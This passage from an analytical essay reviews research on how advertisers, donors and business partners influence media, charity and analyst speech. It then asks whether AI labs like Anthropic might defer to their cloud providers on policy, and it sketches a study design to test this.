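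Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The difference was greatest for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a manufacturer's reputation. An AI lab that depends on a cloud provider should show a similar pattern. The study also found suggestive evidence that less coverage was associated with more fatal accidents.

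The pattern doesn't show how the influence worked. Carmakers may have complained to newspapers, or editors may have avoided the subject without being asked. For an AI lab, the first would be a threat or something close to it, and the second would be anticipatory restraint.

Not all the evidence on news coverage agrees. Reuter and Zitzewitz cite a 2004 study by Miller, who found that the media were just as likely to break stories of accounting fraud in the industries that advertised most as in other industries. But Miller had advertising figures only for whole industries, which may have hidden an effect at individual companies.

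Individual cases show more directly how a funder can discourage speech. Bertrand and colleagues describe several:

- Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States. It stopped in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. The charity denied any connection.
- The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. Peabody Coal, which had often given it money, then stopped. Asked about a missing grant, Peabody replied, "We only give money to our friends".
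- Philip Morris's funding for the national organisation of the Young Women's Christian Association disappeared after it signed a public letter that criticised tobacco marketing.

Peabody's reply is the clearest example of a company punishing an organisation for what it told a regulator. The NAACP's national office considered such pressure common enough to warn its branches about it in 2019. But these cases became public because they were striking or because a court released documents, so they don't show how often funders retaliate.

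### Do competition and a strong reputation help?

Advertising had no measurable effect on mentions in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Reuter and Zitzewitz point out that these newspapers depended much less on fund companies:

| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Link between advertising and favourable mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | Yes |
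| SmartMoney | 16% | Yes |
| Money | 15% | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | None found |
| New York Times | 1.1% | None found |

The newspapers may also have had stronger rules against favouring advertisers, or more to lose from a scandal. Five publications are too few to tell whether low dependence or reputation made the difference. The Journal's column also mostly reported news about funds rather than recommending them, so it had fewer chances to favour advertisers.

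Paul Steiger, who ran the Journal's newsroom for 16 years, has said that some advertisers threatened to leave and some did, but that the paper did not let them influence its reporting. The measurements are consistent with his claim, but in 1996 Kiplinger's printed similar assurances from editors at several publications, including the three magazines where Reuter and Zitzewitz later found a link. A sincere editor may not notice a small bias that appears only across hundreds of recommendations. Statements by Anthropic or OpenAI about their own independence therefore deserve little weight unless other evidence supports them.

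Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers that competed with others for readers were less biased towards advertisers. But competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse, presumably because newspapers could less easily afford to lose a carmaker's advertising.

AI labs face both kinds of competition. If one lab ignores a safety problem, another may win the trust of lawmakers and researchers by raising it, but labs also compete for scarce data centers. None of these studies directly tests whether competition among providers protects a customer that speaks out. Bertrand and colleagues found a stronger link between grants and comments when the donor came from a concentrated industry, but they attribute this to companies in such industries gaining more from lobbying, not to charities having fewer donors to choose from.

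An organization can suffer when the public learns that it sided with a funder. When AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, the Gay & Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation (GLAAD) wrote to regulators in support of the deal. After the press reported that AT&T had given GLAAD money, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. Public attention might also deter a lab from openly defending its provider. But such attention doesn't reliably prevent influence, since the link between grants and comments was stronger for rules that attracted many comments from charities. This is presumably because companies try harder when more is at stake.

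### Technology money, and companies that trade with each other

Technology companies also fund many of the academics who study them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the professors whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of research, but it did not measure whether funded professors wrote differently from unfunded ones, so it provides no evidence about the funding's effect on speech.

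A dispute at New America, a think tank in Washington, is more suggestive. Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had given the think tank millions of dollars. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, a researcher there, publicly praised a European antitrust fine against Google. New America dismissed him two months later, and his team left with him. New America and Google both denied that Google was responsible, and New America blamed Lynn's conduct as a colleague. Lynn's team set up its own organisation and continued to criticise Google, so he wasn't silenced even if Google's money influenced New America.

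The closest match for an AI lab would be a company deciding whether to support a rule disliked by a supplier it depends on, but no sound study of that situation appears to exist. Research on investment banks comes nearer than the studies of charities, because it concerns companies with a continuing business relationship. Reuter and Zitzewitz cite Lin and McNichols (1998) and Michaely and Womack (1999), who found that analysts gave more favourable recommendations to their banks' clients.

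Michaely and Womack also found that shares in newly listed companies did worse after a recommendation from the bank that had handled the listing than after one from an unconnected bank. That makes it harder to argue that the connected analysts simply knew more. But the bank was again the one being paid, and an analyst's report on a client is closer to a sales pitch than to a view on legislation. Evidence about customers who fear a supplier is even weaker and consists mainly of testimony like Perplexity's in the Google search case.

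### How far the results carry over to AI labs

The table compares the relationships in these studies with the one between a lab and its cloud provider.

| Speaker and partner | Who pays | What the partner loses by retaliating | Would outsiders notice deference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity and corporate donor | The donor | An ally, but it saves the grant | Rarely, because grants are hard to trace |
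| Newspaper and carmaker | The carmaker | A place to advertise | Only by comparing many newspapers |
| Magazine and fund company | The fund company | A place to advertise | Hardly, because many funds are similar |
| Lab and cloud provider | Mostly the lab, for compute; the provider, for shares | A large customer, marketplace fees and some of the value of its shares | Probably if the lab reverses a position, but not if it ignores an obscure rule |

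The biggest reason for caution in applying these studies to AI labs is the direction of payment. A donor pays a charity and can punish it by withholding a gift, which saves the donor money. Anthropic pays Amazon, so Amazon would have to give up billions of dollars a year to punish Anthropic by ending its compute contract. The studies are more relevant to what a provider can withhold cheaply, such as new capacity.

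Marketplace sales are the nearest equivalent to advertising revenue, and they make up a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than mutual funds did of Kiplinger's advertising. But the money comes from businesses that want to use Claude, and many of them would buy it another way if a marketplace stopped selling it. When a fund company stopped advertising, the magazine lost all the revenue from that company.

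Labs also have a much stronger interest in AI laws than a homeless shelter has in a telecommunications merger. Bertrand and colleagues found some evidence that charities focused on research or policy responded less to donations than other charities did, but the difference was at best marginally significant. If the difference is real, a lab with settled positions should be harder to influence on its main subjects than on a technical rule it has never discussed.

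Anthropic's contracts are also far larger than these grants. The average company in the charity data gave its grantees a total of $9 million a year, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google alone average more than that every five hours. None of the studies covers relationships this large, so their percentages can't be applied to labs.

The small number of labs also makes a small effect hard to detect. Suppose a lab's policy letters became more like its provider's by 6 percent of a standard deviation after a large deal, as the charities' comments did after a grant. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need about 4,400 letters from before the deal and 4,400 from after it, even if every letter were independent. No lab has published anywhere near that many. Anthropic's public disagreements with its providers are good evidence against a large effect, but they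 are consistent with one as small as those in the charity study.

If the findings apply to labs, Beattie and colleagues' results suggest looking first for omissions on subjects where a provider has a lot to lose. The charity study suggests that any similarity between a lab and its provider will mostly have other causes.

Ordinary cloud customers would make a better sample than labs. Thousands of software companies rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and some of them comment on federal rules. A researcher could compare what the same company wrote before and after it changed provider, especially about rules that its old or new provider opposed. Most of these companies matter much less to their providers than Anthropic does, so the study would probably overstate the pressure on a large lab, but it would at least cover paying customers.
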